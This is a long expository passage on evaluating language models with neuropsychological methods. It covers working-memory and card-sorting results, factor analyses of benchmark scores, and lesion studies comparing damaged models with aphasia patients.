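de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, reported a profile that seems to divide along human lines. They gave six open models of 2024 several working-memory tasks, plus card sorting and the flanker task. These are some of the shares of correct answers:

| Model | 2-back | 3-back | Operation span | 15 digits backward | Card sorting | Card sorting with strategy |
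|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | .75 | .72 | .93 | .21 | .12 | .34 |
| Gemma 2 27B | .72 | .69 | .92 | .59 | .31 | .41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .68 | .67 | .99 | .18 | .31 | .28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .82 | .82 | .99 | .83 | .31 | .50 |
| Qwen2 7B | .89 | .85 | .96 | .00 | .30 | .39 |
| Qwen2 72B | .74 | .70 | .93 | .51 | .32 | .48 |
| People (estimated) | .91 | .75 | .53 | .00 | .77 | – |

The models also repeated 50 digits in order almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. On the flanker task, the models scored well below people when the letters conflicted. De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models have a large working memory but lack the control to use it well.

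The card-sorting failure is severe. Most of the models got about a third of the cards right, which is what a player would get by picking one of the three rules at random each time, since none of the cards was ambiguous. In the strategy version, the prompt included instructions to keep a rule after "correct", choose a different one after "incorrect", and ignore all but the latest feedback. A player who followed these instructions exactly would make about two errors per rule and, since each rule lasted 10 to 15 cards, would get 80–87% right. The best model got 50% right, or 52% when the prompt also organised the instructions under headings. The headings lowered Gemma 27B's score from 41% to 20%.

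However, the errors don't look like human inflexibility. People in the reference study kept using the old rule on 12% of cards and made other errors on 9%. With the basic prompt, Llama 70B used the old rule on only 4% of cards and made other errors on 65%. These models mostly never found a rule, so they usually had no old one to keep using.

Reasoning models produced mixed results. On conflicting flanker trials, written reasoning raised accuracy from .47 to .91 in a version of Llama 8B and from .64 to .99 in a larger Qwen model, but used several hundred tokens per answer. It didn't reliably help with memory spans. On card sorting, the reasoning version of Llama 8B scored between .14 and .30, no better than the ordinary version. Qwen3 8B reached .53 with the strategy prompt, compared with .39 for the older, non-reasoning Qwen2 7B. Some of the reasoning reached the 30,000-token limit without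 producing an answer. Qwen3 8B also didn't follow the prompt's advice, and after a correct answer it generated text questioning whether the rule had changed.

### Testing the "weak control" explanation

The models did better than people on operation span and worse on card sorting. General weakness can't explain this crossover, which is the kind Shallice required. But the tasks differ in more than their demand for control. A model can reread the items in operation span but has to infer the rule in card sorting, so the profile could reflect a difference between copying and inferring, without involving a separate "control" ability.

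Matching the tasks for difficulty, as the Chapmans recommended, would help only to a limited extent. Forward span was so easy for these models that it could not separate good from poor performers. An evaluator could lengthen the digit strings and simplify the card sorting until healthy people found the two tasks equally hard, but one might still be much harder than the other for a model. Varying the demand for control while keeping the need for rereading and inference constant would be more informative, for example by comparing performance on a first rule with performance after the rule changes.

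The "strong memory" half of the conclusion also depends on the task and the comparison group. All six models scored below the estimated human level on 2-back. On 3-back, four of the six scored between .67 and .72, little or no better than never answering "match", which would score .67 on Gong and colleagues' sequences. The human figures come from other studies with different procedures. Hou and colleagues, using another human sample and many smaller models, found the opposite on operation span, where models scored .58 and people scored .76.

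de Langis and colleagues say that the models' working-memory capacity showed no human-like correlation with their other executive functions. With six models, a correlation has to reach .81 to be statistically significant. In their published scores, backward span and card sorting correlate at .32 with the basic prompt but .74 with the strategy prompt. The data are compatible with no relationship or a strong one.

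Results from newer models also weaken the claim that language models in general lack control. In Haznitrama and colleagues' battery, more models reached the human range on card sorting than on any other test, and the best models did so on text versions with no strategy advice. Poor card sorting may well be a real weakness of the models that de Langis and colleagues tested, but it doesn't necessarily come with a long digit span.

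### Thirteen tasks and 54 models

Six models are too few to show whether tests form groups. Hou and colleagues' CogBattery covers 54 open models from 23 families, where a family is a series such as Llama or Gemma. The models range from 0.36 billion to 141 billion weights. Each did text versions of 13 tasks in five groups:

- Working memory: digit span, n-back and operation span.
- Cognitive control: Stroop, flanker and go/no-go, in which the player has to respond to one signal and hold back at another.
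- Episodic memory: learning a word list, recognising studied words among related ones, and remembering who said something.
- Social reasoning: working out what story characters believe, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs.
- Metacognition: rating confidence in an answer, and betting on it.

For each task, Hou and colleagues took human results from an earlier study, usually with each participant's own data. No people did the text versions, so differences between people and models may partly come from the adaptation. These are some of the main comparisons:

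| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Digit span: forward accuracy minus backward | .047 | .419 |
| 2-back: false alarms to ordinary letters | .071 | .328 |
| Stroop: increase in errors with conflict | .051 | .371 |
| Flanker: increase in errors with conflict | .059 | .125 |
| Go/no-go: responses to the "hold back" signal | .214 | .254 |
| Word list: words gained per round | 1.55 | −.29 |
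| False-belief stories: correct answers | .983 | .772 |

The mix of model families in the sample could explain the flanker and go/no-go differences. The other differences are too large for that explanation, but some have little to do with the ability in the task's name. For example, people recalled 7.2 of 16 words in the first round and improved with practice. Models recalled 13.5 in the first round because the list was still visible, so their lack of improvement doesn't show whether they can learn.

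The confidence results show how much the answer format can matter. Hou and colleagues measured how often a correct answer would receive a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, with .5 meaning that confidence is uninformative. People scored .714 and models scored .573. But in the 41 models with enough data, the probabilities assigned to the answer options scored .763. These probabilities contained information about which answers were likely to be right that the models' stated confidence did not fully reflect.

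In the betting task, 37 of the 54 models always bet the same amount. When Hou and colleagues replaced the amounts with the letters A and B, and then swapped which letter stood for which amount, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. So the constant bets mostly reflected a preference for a label. An evaluator who took them as a sign of poor self-knowledge would have misdiagnosed models such as Gemma 3 27B, which classified 87% of the items correctly but always bet low.

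### The same direction for different reasons

Models often show the same effects as people. In 2-back, both answer "match" more often to lures (recent letters in the wrong position) than to ordinary non-matching letters. In Stroop, both make more errors when the word conflicts with the colour. Researchers sometimes take such similarities as evidence that models and people process the task alike.

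This is weak evidence because an effect can only go up or down, so two unrelated systems will agree half the time by chance. Different processes may also produce effects in the same direction. A person may accept a lure because the letter feels familiar, while a model may accept it because it has trouble telling nearby positions apart, or because it answers "match" to many letters and slightly more often to lures.

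The size and type of the errors help distinguish these explanations. Familiarity doesn't easily explain why models accepted about a third of the ordinary letters, or why they hardly distinguished true matches from lures. Their rate of "match" answers was only .048 higher for true matches than for lures, compared with .367 in people. The excess of false alarms remained when Hou and colleagues left out the sixteen models that gave nearly the same answer every time.

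In the Stroop task, models' accuracy fell from .926 to .555 when word and colour conflicted, while people's fell only from .976 to .925. Models answered with the word instead of the colour on 37.6% of conflicting trials, and people did so on 4.2%. But the text version replaces coloured ink with a label that states the colour, so the model has to choose between two pieces of text. A wrong answer may only mean that it used the wrong one.

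Hou and colleagues also checked whether the gaps remained in models that met a minimum standard on each task. The 32 models that met it on n-back still had a false-alarm rate .266 higher than humans did. But the standard was low, and only three of the 32, all small reasoning models, averaged at least 80% correct across matches and non-matches. Larger models were not consistently more human-like. Among the nine largest non-reasoning models, the Stroop gap shrank to .043, but the n-back gap was .351.

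### Do the cognitive groups predict anything?

Hou and colleagues reduced each model's results to one score per task and ran a principal component analysis on the scores. The first component accounted for 39% of the variance and correlated at .80 with the logarithm of model size. Removing the effect of size lowered that share to 27%, so size did not fully explain the component. Parallel analysis also supported a second dimension, but its composition changed greatly depending on the model families in the sample.

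When the tasks were sorted into five cognitive groups, the models' scores on tasks in the same group correlated no more strongly than their scores on tasks in different groups, with an average difference of −.02. Digit span and n-back correlated at .32 in people but at .08 in models. The models' scores were highly reliable, so random error doesn't account for the weak correlation. Digit span correlated more strongly with Stroop, at .44, although the two belong to different groups and correlated at only .06 in people. A low n-back score in one of these models therefore gives an evaluator little reason to expect a low digit span.

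Hou and colleagues then tested whether the groups helped to predict scores. They left out one model family at a time and predicted its score on each task from a general dimension based on the other 12 tasks. Next, they added the scores on the other tasks in the same cognitive group as predictors. If the groups reflected real abilities, adding a model's digit span and operation span scores should predict its n-back score better than its general level alone.

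Adding the cognitive groups reduced the prediction error by 3%, but the plausible range ran from a 6% increase to a 6% reduction. Hou and colleagues tried all 600,600 ways to divide the 13 tasks into groups of three, three, three, two and two, and 14.6% of them predicted at least as well as the cognitive groups. A cognitive theory of how the tasks are related should outperform more of the alternatives.

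A test that can't detect groups would give the same result, so Hou and colleagues simulated models whose tasks grouped about as strongly as people's. In 97 of 100 simulations, no more than 5% of random groupings matched the true one, so the method would probably have detected groups as strong as those in people. But a direct comparison of people and models on the five tasks both had done was inconclusive.

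Hou and colleagues caution that their results cannot show that models lack these abilities. The results cover only 13 text tasks, and the demands of the format may hide what the tasks have in common. If all the models had the same working-memory capacity, their scores would differ for other reasons and the tasks wouldn't group together, just as scores on a copying task that every model does perfectly can't correlate with other scores. The lack of groups undermines diagnosing a working-memory deficit from one or two tests, but it doesn't show whether models have a working memory.

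### A general factor in benchmark scores

Researchers had already found a dominant general dimension in scores on ordinary benchmarks. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and described three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. According to Kearns, the statistical fit was poor, and the comprehension factor correlated at .70 with the logarithm of model size.

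In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to fit four human abilities, including reasoning and quantitative knowledge, to the scores of 591 language models. They found no acceptable way to divide the benchmarks among the four abilities. A statistical model with one general factor and a smaller factor for reading and knowledge fitted well, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Krakauer reports that they preferred to call the general factor achievement rather than intelligence.

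Haznitrama and colleagues repeated the exercise with 156 models and ten benchmarks of science, coding, mathematics, instruction-following and other skills. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor ranged from .77 to .94. The loadings for a set of hard science questions and a coding test imply that scores on the two correlate at .87.

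This makes it hard to build a reliable profile from such benchmarks. If two of them correlate at .87 and each has an excellent reliability of .95, the difference between their scores has a reliability of only (.95 − .87)/(1 − .87), or about .62. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that their neuropsychological tests are needed because ordinary benchmarks overlap so much.

Their own evidence for specific abilities is mixed. Across ten models, the average score on their battery correlated at .86 with the average benchmark score. But hard card sorting correlated at only .24 with another test of switching between tasks, and the spatial memory test correlated at .43 with a test of keeping track of a long text. We would expect the first correlation to be higher because averages are more reliable than single tests, but the other two give little support for the ability labels. The strongest evidence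 for a distinct ability is for image-based reasoning, which correlated at .87 with a visual puzzle benchmark, though across just six models, and at only .09 with the general average.

### Model size, release dates and related models

A strong general factor can arise without a general ability. Suppose scores on two benchmarks are uncorrelated among the models of any one year, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each. If newer models score 30 points higher than older ones on both, a sample split equally between old and new models will show a correlation of 225/(225 + 100), or .69. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping text and that companies optimise them for known benchmarks, which can also make scores rise together.

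Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variance in four benchmarks among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from after the arrival of reasoning models. The drop might mean that models are becoming more specialised, but both samples are small. Scores from four models have at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance, and usually much more, even if the scores were random.

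Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks and argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from .64 to .48, which suggests that size explains a good part of what the tasks share, but not all of it. Kearns also compared two factor analyses. An ordinary one produced a single factor with 72% of the shared variance. The other included size and transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for levelling off near 100%, and it produced three factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. This difference doesn't show that size was responsible, because the transformation alone had almost the same effect (41%, 37% and 14%).

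Related models also make the results look more certain than they are. If $n$ models come from families with an average of $m$ members, and the scores of family members correlate at $\rho$, the sample is worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. For CogBattery's 54 models in 23 families, a $\rho$ of .8 would leave about 26. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 to 591 partly to remove near-duplicates. Kearns used the same leaderboard and left out only models with incomplete results, so a sample of 4,395 may be worth far fewer.

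Similarities within a model family can also create false groups. If one company trains all its models heavily on both coding and mathematics, the two will appear to form an ability, even though only that company's training links them. To guard against this, Hou and colleagues resampled whole families when estimating uncertainty. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a similar check, which repeats a questionnaire's factor analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer's models each time. Neither method can correct for what all developers have in common, such as training on much the same internet text.

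### Human ability lists as checklists

Some evaluators take a list of abilities from human research instead of looking for structure in models. The usual source is Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *M3GIA* (2024) used five of the broad abilities to test models that handle both images and text.

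*A Definition of AGI* uses ten broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the human list has 16, and the definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones. Each of the ten counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 out of 10 for working memory, and zero for storing new long-term memories. The equal weights were chosen to favour breadth and aren't based on any analysis of scores.

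A human ability profile can serve as a checklist even if models don't have the same ability structure as people. If the question is whether a system can do what a well-educated adult can do, a missing ability counts against it regardless of how its scores group together. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the approach for naming its comparison group precisely, but notes that it leaves unclear whether a system that succeeds only when prompted meets the standard.

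However, *A Definition of AGI* also calls its framework a diagnostic tool, and that claim does depend on how abilities group together. Its working-memory score covers remembering digits, voices and pictures, navigating a space, and answering questions about long videos. People who do badly on some of these tend to do badly on others, which gives psychologists a reason to combine them. A model might get 4 out of 10 because it handles text perfectly but can't process video. A developer who tried to improve its memory in general would be working on the wrong problem.

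## Tracing a deficit to a damaged part

A developer who knew which part of a network caused a low score would know where to start a repair. The accountant's clinician attributed her working-memory deficit to the bruised frontal lobes on her scan. The scan shows only where the damage is, so the clinician relied on research with many other patients to conclude that damage there can cause such a deficit.

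### Mapping symptoms onto the brain

The main method in this research is lesion-symptom mapping (a lesion is an area of damaged tissue). Researchers scan a large group of patients, mark the damage on each scan and fit all the scans to one standard brain. At each point, they compare the test scores of patients with and without damage there. Suppose 30 of 100 stroke patients have damage at a certain point and repeat 4.0 digits on average, while the other 70 repeat 5.5. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, allowing for the thousands of points tested, the researchers conclude that digit span depends on tissue at or near that point. They can't always locate the tissue more precisely, because strokes follow blood vessels and tend to damage neighbouring areas together.

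Clinicians often want to infer the location of brain damage from a patient's symptoms. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, measured how well this works for aphasia, an impairment of language caused by brain damage. They sorted the picture-naming errors of 214 stroke patients into types, such as words with a related meaning or a similar sound, and used the share of each type to predict how much damage each patient had in 24 language regions. In the best-predicted region, the errors explained 26% of the variation in damage between patients. Error patterns therefore give some information about where the damage is, but far too little to replace a scan.

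### Recovery, distant effects and individual differences

Researchers who use such maps to explain how the mind works usually assume that damage removes a component without adding anything new, that the remaining components work as before, and that everyone had the same components to begin with. The psychologist Alfonso Caramazza discussed these assumptions in the 1980s.

Recovery is a problem for the second assumption. Researchers often test stroke patients six months or more after the stroke, when other regions may have taken over some of the damaged region's functions. A normal score at that point doesn't prove that the damaged region was unnecessary before the stroke. The accountant took her tests eight months after her accident, so her scores also reflect any recovery she had made.

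Damage to one region can also reduce activity in distant, uninjured regions connected to it, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. A patient may then fail a test because an uninjured region no longer receives its usual input. The scan would show the injury but not the region that had stopped working normally.

The third assumption is only roughly true. Most people depend mainly on the left half of the brain for language, but some depend on the right, so the same stroke can leave one person unable to speak and another almost unaffected. Fridriksson and colleagues studied only people who had aphasia after a left-sided stroke, so they had no data on people who had such a stroke without developing aphasia. Individual differences partly average out in a large sample, but recovery and distant effects may not, because they can distort many patients' results in the same way.

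### Opposite deficits in one network

Even if all three assumptions held, a double dissociation might not reveal two separate components. The patient CAV read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. The traditional explanation would be that the brain has a separate component for each kind of word. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, tested this reasoning by damaging an artificial neural network that had no such components.

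Bullinaria describes the network, which learned to read 40 words, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. It converted letters into meanings of up to 98 features, and then into sounds. "Clean-up" units helped it turn an approximate meaning into the exact one. Concrete words had more features than abstract words, so they benefited more from these units. The network mainly lost abstract words when Plaut cut connections leading from the letters, and mainly lost concrete words when he cut connections to the clean-up units.

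Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, point out that random damage at either of Plaut's sites could produce either deficit. They repeated the experiment with a simpler network without clean-up units, training ten versions and damaging ten copies of each. Cutting connections between letters and meanings usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies had more trouble with concrete words. Cutting connections among the meaning units almost always impaired concrete words more.

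Plaut's result shows that a double dissociation doesn't prove there is a separate module for each kind of word. The location of damage still mattered in his network, since the two sites were important to different degrees for the two kinds of word. Bullinaria argues that the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call such sites modules. He also warns that very small networks can produce double dissociations that disappear in larger ones, because a single unit may have such a large effect that it acts as a module.

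Researchers can also create a double dissociation by selecting extreme cases. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations were just the two ends of a bell curve. If 100 equally severe random lesions produce results scattered around an average, the cases at the two extremes may look like opposite disorders. Published case studies carry the same risk, because researchers are more likely to report patients with striking deficits.

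### A transistor for Donkey Kong

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the lesion method on a system that engineers fully understand. They disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in a simulation of the chip from an early Atari games console, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 affected only one or two games. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of these were "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because transistors carry out simple operations such as parts of an addition, and a game fails if it needs an operation that the damaged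 chip can't perform.

The experiment shows that a part need not be specialised for a task that fails without it. The weaker conclusion, that this game needs this transistor, is still correct. Jonas and Kording also suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. Similarly, an evaluator who disables part of a language model and sees its n-back score fall has not shown that the part is specialised for working memory. To show that, the evaluator would also need to know which other tasks fail.

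### Why models are easier to study than patients

Researchers can damage a language model much more precisely than an accident or stroke damages a brain. They can set chosen weights to zero, test the model, and then restore the weights exactly. They can also repeat the damage in as many copies as they like, and compare the test results with those of an intact copy and of copies with random damage of the same size.

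Copies of a model also have identical components, and a damaged copy doesn't learn to recover unless someone retrains it. But its remaining parts may not work as before. Each layer uses the results of earlier layers, so damage early in the network can send later layers numbers unlike any they received in training, and their response to those numbers may produce strange output. Later layers can also hide damage. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that when they disabled one attention layer, later layers often partly made up for the loss.

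### An aphasia test for text

Most of the 2026 lesion studies described here concern language, where researchers can compare damaged models with large collections of patients' speech. Ordinary aphasia tests don't suit a model that only processes text, because they involve naming pictures, listening and speaking. They also assess how well patients communicate their needs and intentions, which a model may not have in the same sense. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025) therefore worked with speech therapists to adapt a short clinical test for text. Their version, described in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, has four parts with five items each.

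| Part | Example | What the scorer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Connected text | Describe your first job | 19 features of aphasic speech, such as missing words or repeated phrases |
| Word comprehension | Choose the animal with a mane from six words | The right word |
| Sentence comprehension | "Do you cut the grass with an axe?" | The right yes-or-no answer |
| Repetition | "The sun rises in the East." | An exact copy |

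Even these adapted tasks may measure something different in a model than in a person. For example, Roll and colleagues treat the repetition task as a test of whether the model can copy text exactly, not as a test of memory for speech.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the connected text. Its ratings were compared with those of speech therapists using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With common features weighted more heavily, the therapists' agreement with one another was .29, and Gemini's agreement with their majority verdict was .26. Gemini was about as consistent with the therapists as they were with one another, but neither figure is high enough to trust a single rating. Averaging thousands of ratings reduces random error but not any consistent bias in Gemini's ratings.

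### Damage to attention and feed-forward networks

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, used the battery to test whether damage to different parts of a model causes different symptoms. Each layer of a typical language model applies attention, then a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Roll and colleagues took five models with about a billion weights each and set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights to zero in one part of one layer at a time. They collected 112,426 responses across 2,528 such lesions.

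Symptoms were about equally common after both kinds of damage, appearing in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. Feed-forward damage led to slightly more unclear, off-topic and formulaic text, while attention damage led to relatively more problems resembling disrupted fluency or speech sounds. The rates of individual symptoms differed by a few percentage points at most. This difference in the mix of symptoms was statistically reliable and recurred across model families, but it was too small to identify the damaged part from a single response.

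The symptoms also depended on which layers were damaged. Missing grammatical words and very short sentences were most common after damage to the earliest layers, while false starts and repeated phrases peaked with damage about 60% of the way through the network. Damage more than about 70% of the way through had almost no effect on the symptoms, but the last layers may do things the battery doesn't test.

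Roll and colleagues also scored 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech transcripts. Five sixths came from people with aphasia and the rest from people without it.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Model texts |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

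Several symptoms were rarer in the model texts, which isn't surprising because some of those texts came from undamaged models. The mix of symptoms also differed, which is more informative. Models rarely seemed to search for a word but often repeated themselves. Some of this repetition may have occurred because Roll and colleagues generated the text by always choosing the most probable next token, which encourages loops. A clinician might call the repetition perseveration, but it may not have the same cause as a patient's failure to give up an old card-sorting rule.

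The symptoms also combined differently in damaged models than in people. In a smaller set of texts rated by speech therapists, 50 of 306 human texts matched a classic aphasia syndrome, while none of the 255 texts from damaged models did. The results may not apply to larger models, since Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms when they damaged a single layer of a model with seven billion weights.

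### A lesion that works for one story

Damage chosen to produce a particular syndrome can look more convincing. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal would make a model sound like a patient with aphasia. Each attention head performs one of a layer's parallel lookups. The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They trained a classifier on patients' transcripts to recognise Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. The classifier also had a category for ordinary machine gibberish.

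The search began by disabling each head separately and ranking them by how aphasic the resulting answer was. It then disabled more heads in that order until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 50%, and restored any that weren't needed. Across the 11 models, two tasks and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia), it succeeded in 54 of 66 cases. In one model, disabling 101 heads reduced the Cinderella story to a few broken phrases, although the model still answered that it knew the story.

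The researchers then tried the same lesions on other prompts. The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers, but they still caused general damage. Across all the successful lesions, the typical score on the text battery's 15 short-answer items fell from 8.5 to 4.

The result is probably narrow because the search tried many combinations of heads and kept one that gave the desired answer to a single prompt. The selected heads may have had little to do with grammar or meaning in general. They resemble the Donkey Kong transistors, which were necessary for one game but not specialised for it. The lesions for the two types also shared about half their heads, so the two types are less likely to rely on separate systems.

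Another method's effects carried over better to new prompts. The researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations on patients' transcripts and on those of healthy people. When they added that difference to an undamaged model's activations, the classifier found the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers. The models therefore represent differences between types of aphasic speech, but the search had not traced those differences to a few heads.

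### Comparing damaged models with patients

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, asked whether damaged models and aphasic patients have trouble with the same words. They used results from 88 patients who named 175 pictures. They damaged LLaVA, a model that processes both images and text, by adding random noise to the weights of one layer at a time, and collected about 37 million answers from it.

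People choose a word by its meaning and then assemble its sounds, whereas LLaVA produces text and has no component for assembling sounds. Before comparing the errors, Yang and colleagues therefore predicted that the model's correct answers and meaning-related errors would occur on the same pictures as patients', but that its similar-sounding words and unrelated invented words would not. They made no firm prediction for two other categories. The table shows, for each type of response, how strongly the patients' and the model's rates correlated across the 175 pictures.

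| Response | Example for a picture of a cat | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | .50 |
| Unrelated word | "spoon" | .44 |
| No response | | .42 |
| Similar meaning and sound | "rat" | .41 |
| Invented word with a similar sound | "cag" | .35 |
| Similar meaning | "dog" | .32 |
| Similar-sounding word | "mat" | .11 |
| Unrelated invented word | "blorf" | .08 |

The results fit the prediction, but the boundary is less clear than it looks. Only the last two correlations were not statistically significant, and that doesn't prove they differ from the others, just as scores on either side of a cut-off don't prove a dissociation. The plausible range was .17 to .46 for words with a similar meaning and −.04 to .26 for similar-sounding words, so the two overlap. When Yang and colleagues damaged layer 19 alone, the correlation for similar-sounding words reached .27, although that was the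 highest of 40 layers and may partly reflect chance.

Patients and a model can find the same pictures difficult for different reasons. Excluding cases with no response, the patients' most common error on a picture was never the model's. The noise also didn't clearly reproduce recovery, since the amount that best matched the patients' results did not reliably fall as they improved over several sessions.

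To compare damaged models with patients' brains, Fridriksson and colleagues damaged the same LLaVA model and entered its error rates into the formula that predicts brain damage from patients' errors. In 67% of naming tests and 68% of sentence-completion tests, the predicted damage resembled that of the five patients with the most similar errors more closely than that of random patients. About 50% would be expected by chance.

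However, this comparison is weak evidence about how the model works. The formula came from patients, and the only data from the model were its error rates. An invented list of error rates could pass the same test if patients with similar error rates tended to have similar brain damage. The result therefore mainly confirms that the formula works for people, not that parts of the model correspond to parts of the brain.

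### Weaknesses in undamaged models

Researchers created all these deficits deliberately. An undamaged model that fails at card sorting may never have learned the skill, in which case there is no broken part to find. Even before the search disabled any heads, the models in the Cinderella experiment typically got only about 8.5 of the 15 short-answer items right.

Finding a change that improves an undamaged model's performance is a more useful way to explain why it fails. Gong did this for n-back by partly erasing the identity of competing letters. The improvement is causal evidence that those letters interfered with performance in the models Gong tested, but it doesn't show that the same interference causes failures in other memory tasks.

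A lesion study could test for a broader working-memory component. Researchers would disable the suspected heads, then check whether scores fell on n-back, digit span and other memory tasks but not on equally difficult vocabulary questions. They would repeat the tests with new questions and compare the results with those from random lesions of the same size. Since n-back and digit span were almost uncorrelated across the models in CogBattery, there may be no single component whose loss impairs both. The same design could test a claim about executive control by comparing performance before and after a rule change.

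### Skills lost through compression or further training

A model can also lose a skill it once had, which is closer to what happens to an injured patient. This can happen when developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run, either by removing layers or by storing its weights less precisely. Removing a few layers resembles a stroke because the damage is concentrated in one place, while rounding every weight is more like a disease that affects the whole brain.

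Fridriksson and colleagues cite 2025 research in which models kept their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after 40% of their layers were removed. Their ability to predict the next token in new text got steadily worse as layers were removed, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the loss. This is measured evidence of an acquired decline, although worse next-token prediction doesn't show which practical skills have suffered.

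Bullinaria's simulated networks lost rare and irregular items before common and regular ones, even when the damage was random. If language models behave similarly, compression would impair unusual tasks first, while scores on a test of common tasks could stay normal. The model would then lose some skills before others because it had learned them less well, even if no separate component handled them.

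Further training can erase skills because the same weights contribute to many of them. In a reading network that Bullinaria describes, extra practice on "pint" made the pronunciation of "tint" less accurate, because the changes that helped with the long vowel in "pint" were wrong for the short one in "tint". Practice on "dint" improved "tint", and practice on "comb" hardly affected it. Training a language model for a new task may similarly weaken an older skill without changing any code or removing any part of the network.

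Damage sometimes leaves part of a skill intact. Bullinaria notes that damaged networks can often relearn quickly because much of the original information remains. If a little retraining restores performance on many examples that were not in the retraining data, the model probably still had part of the skill. If the model improves only on the examples it practised, it may just have memorised them. Developers can check this by retraining a copy and comparing it with both the damaged version and the original.

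## Whether a profile predicts failures in use and guides repair

Clinicians and developers can often help without knowing which part is damaged, as long as test scores predict failures in use. The accountant's clinician expected interruptions to disrupt his calculations, so she recommended using paper and setting aside quiet hours. But she had only watched him take tests in a quiet room, and her advice depended on how well such tests predict performance during a working day.

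### Executive tests and daily life

Researchers often check this by correlating test scores with questionnaires in which patients, relatives or teachers rate how often someone loses track of a task or acts on impulse. *Do performance‐based measures and ratings of executive function assess the same construct?* (Toplak, West and Stanovich, 2013) covers 286 such correlations from 20 studies. Only 68 were statistically significant, and the median correlation was .19, so a typical test and rating share less than 4% of their variance.

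Unreliable tests explain only part of the weak correlation between tests and ratings. If a test had a reliability of .6, about that of a Stroop interference score, and the ratings had a reliability of .9, correcting for error would raise the correlation from .19 to .26. Toplak and colleagues conclude that tests capture how efficiently people think, while ratings capture how well they pursue their goals.

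The ratings may also be at fault. Buchanan (2016), in *Self-Report Measures of Executive Function Problems Correlate With Personality*, found that people's reports of their own executive problems correlated with their personality but not with their test results. The participants were not patients, but the finding is a reason to be careful about treating questionnaire answers as an accurate record of daily life.

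Several tests together predict everyday functioning better than one. Chaytor, Schmitter-Edgecombe and Burr (2006), in *Improving the ecological validity of executive functioning assessment*, found that Trail Making, card sorting, Stroop and a word-fluency test together explained 18–20% of the variance in everyday executive ability. In a meta-analysis of people with mild cognitive impairment, McAlister and colleagues found that cognitive tests explained an average of 23% of the variance in daily functioning. The figure was 28% when someone who knew the patient described the patient's functioning and 21% when patients described their own.

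The 23% figure corresponds to a correlation of .48, which isn't much for predicting an individual's daily functioning. If the same correlation held for the accountant's index, about 81% of people with her score would have below-average daily functioning, but only about 16% would be in the lowest 5%, where her test score is. Some people with low scores keep good lists, and some have jobs where their weakness rarely matters. Chaytor and colleagues therefore also assessed people's coping strategies and the demands of their surroundings.

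Good test scores can also fail to predict everyday problems. *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* describes patients with frontal-lobe injuries who do fairly well on standard tests but have serious difficulties at home and at work. Standard tests rarely require planning for more than a few minutes or managing competing tasks. Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess therefore had patients run errands in a hospital or a shopping area. The patients had to buy certain items, write down information and get to a particular place without breaking arbitrary rules.

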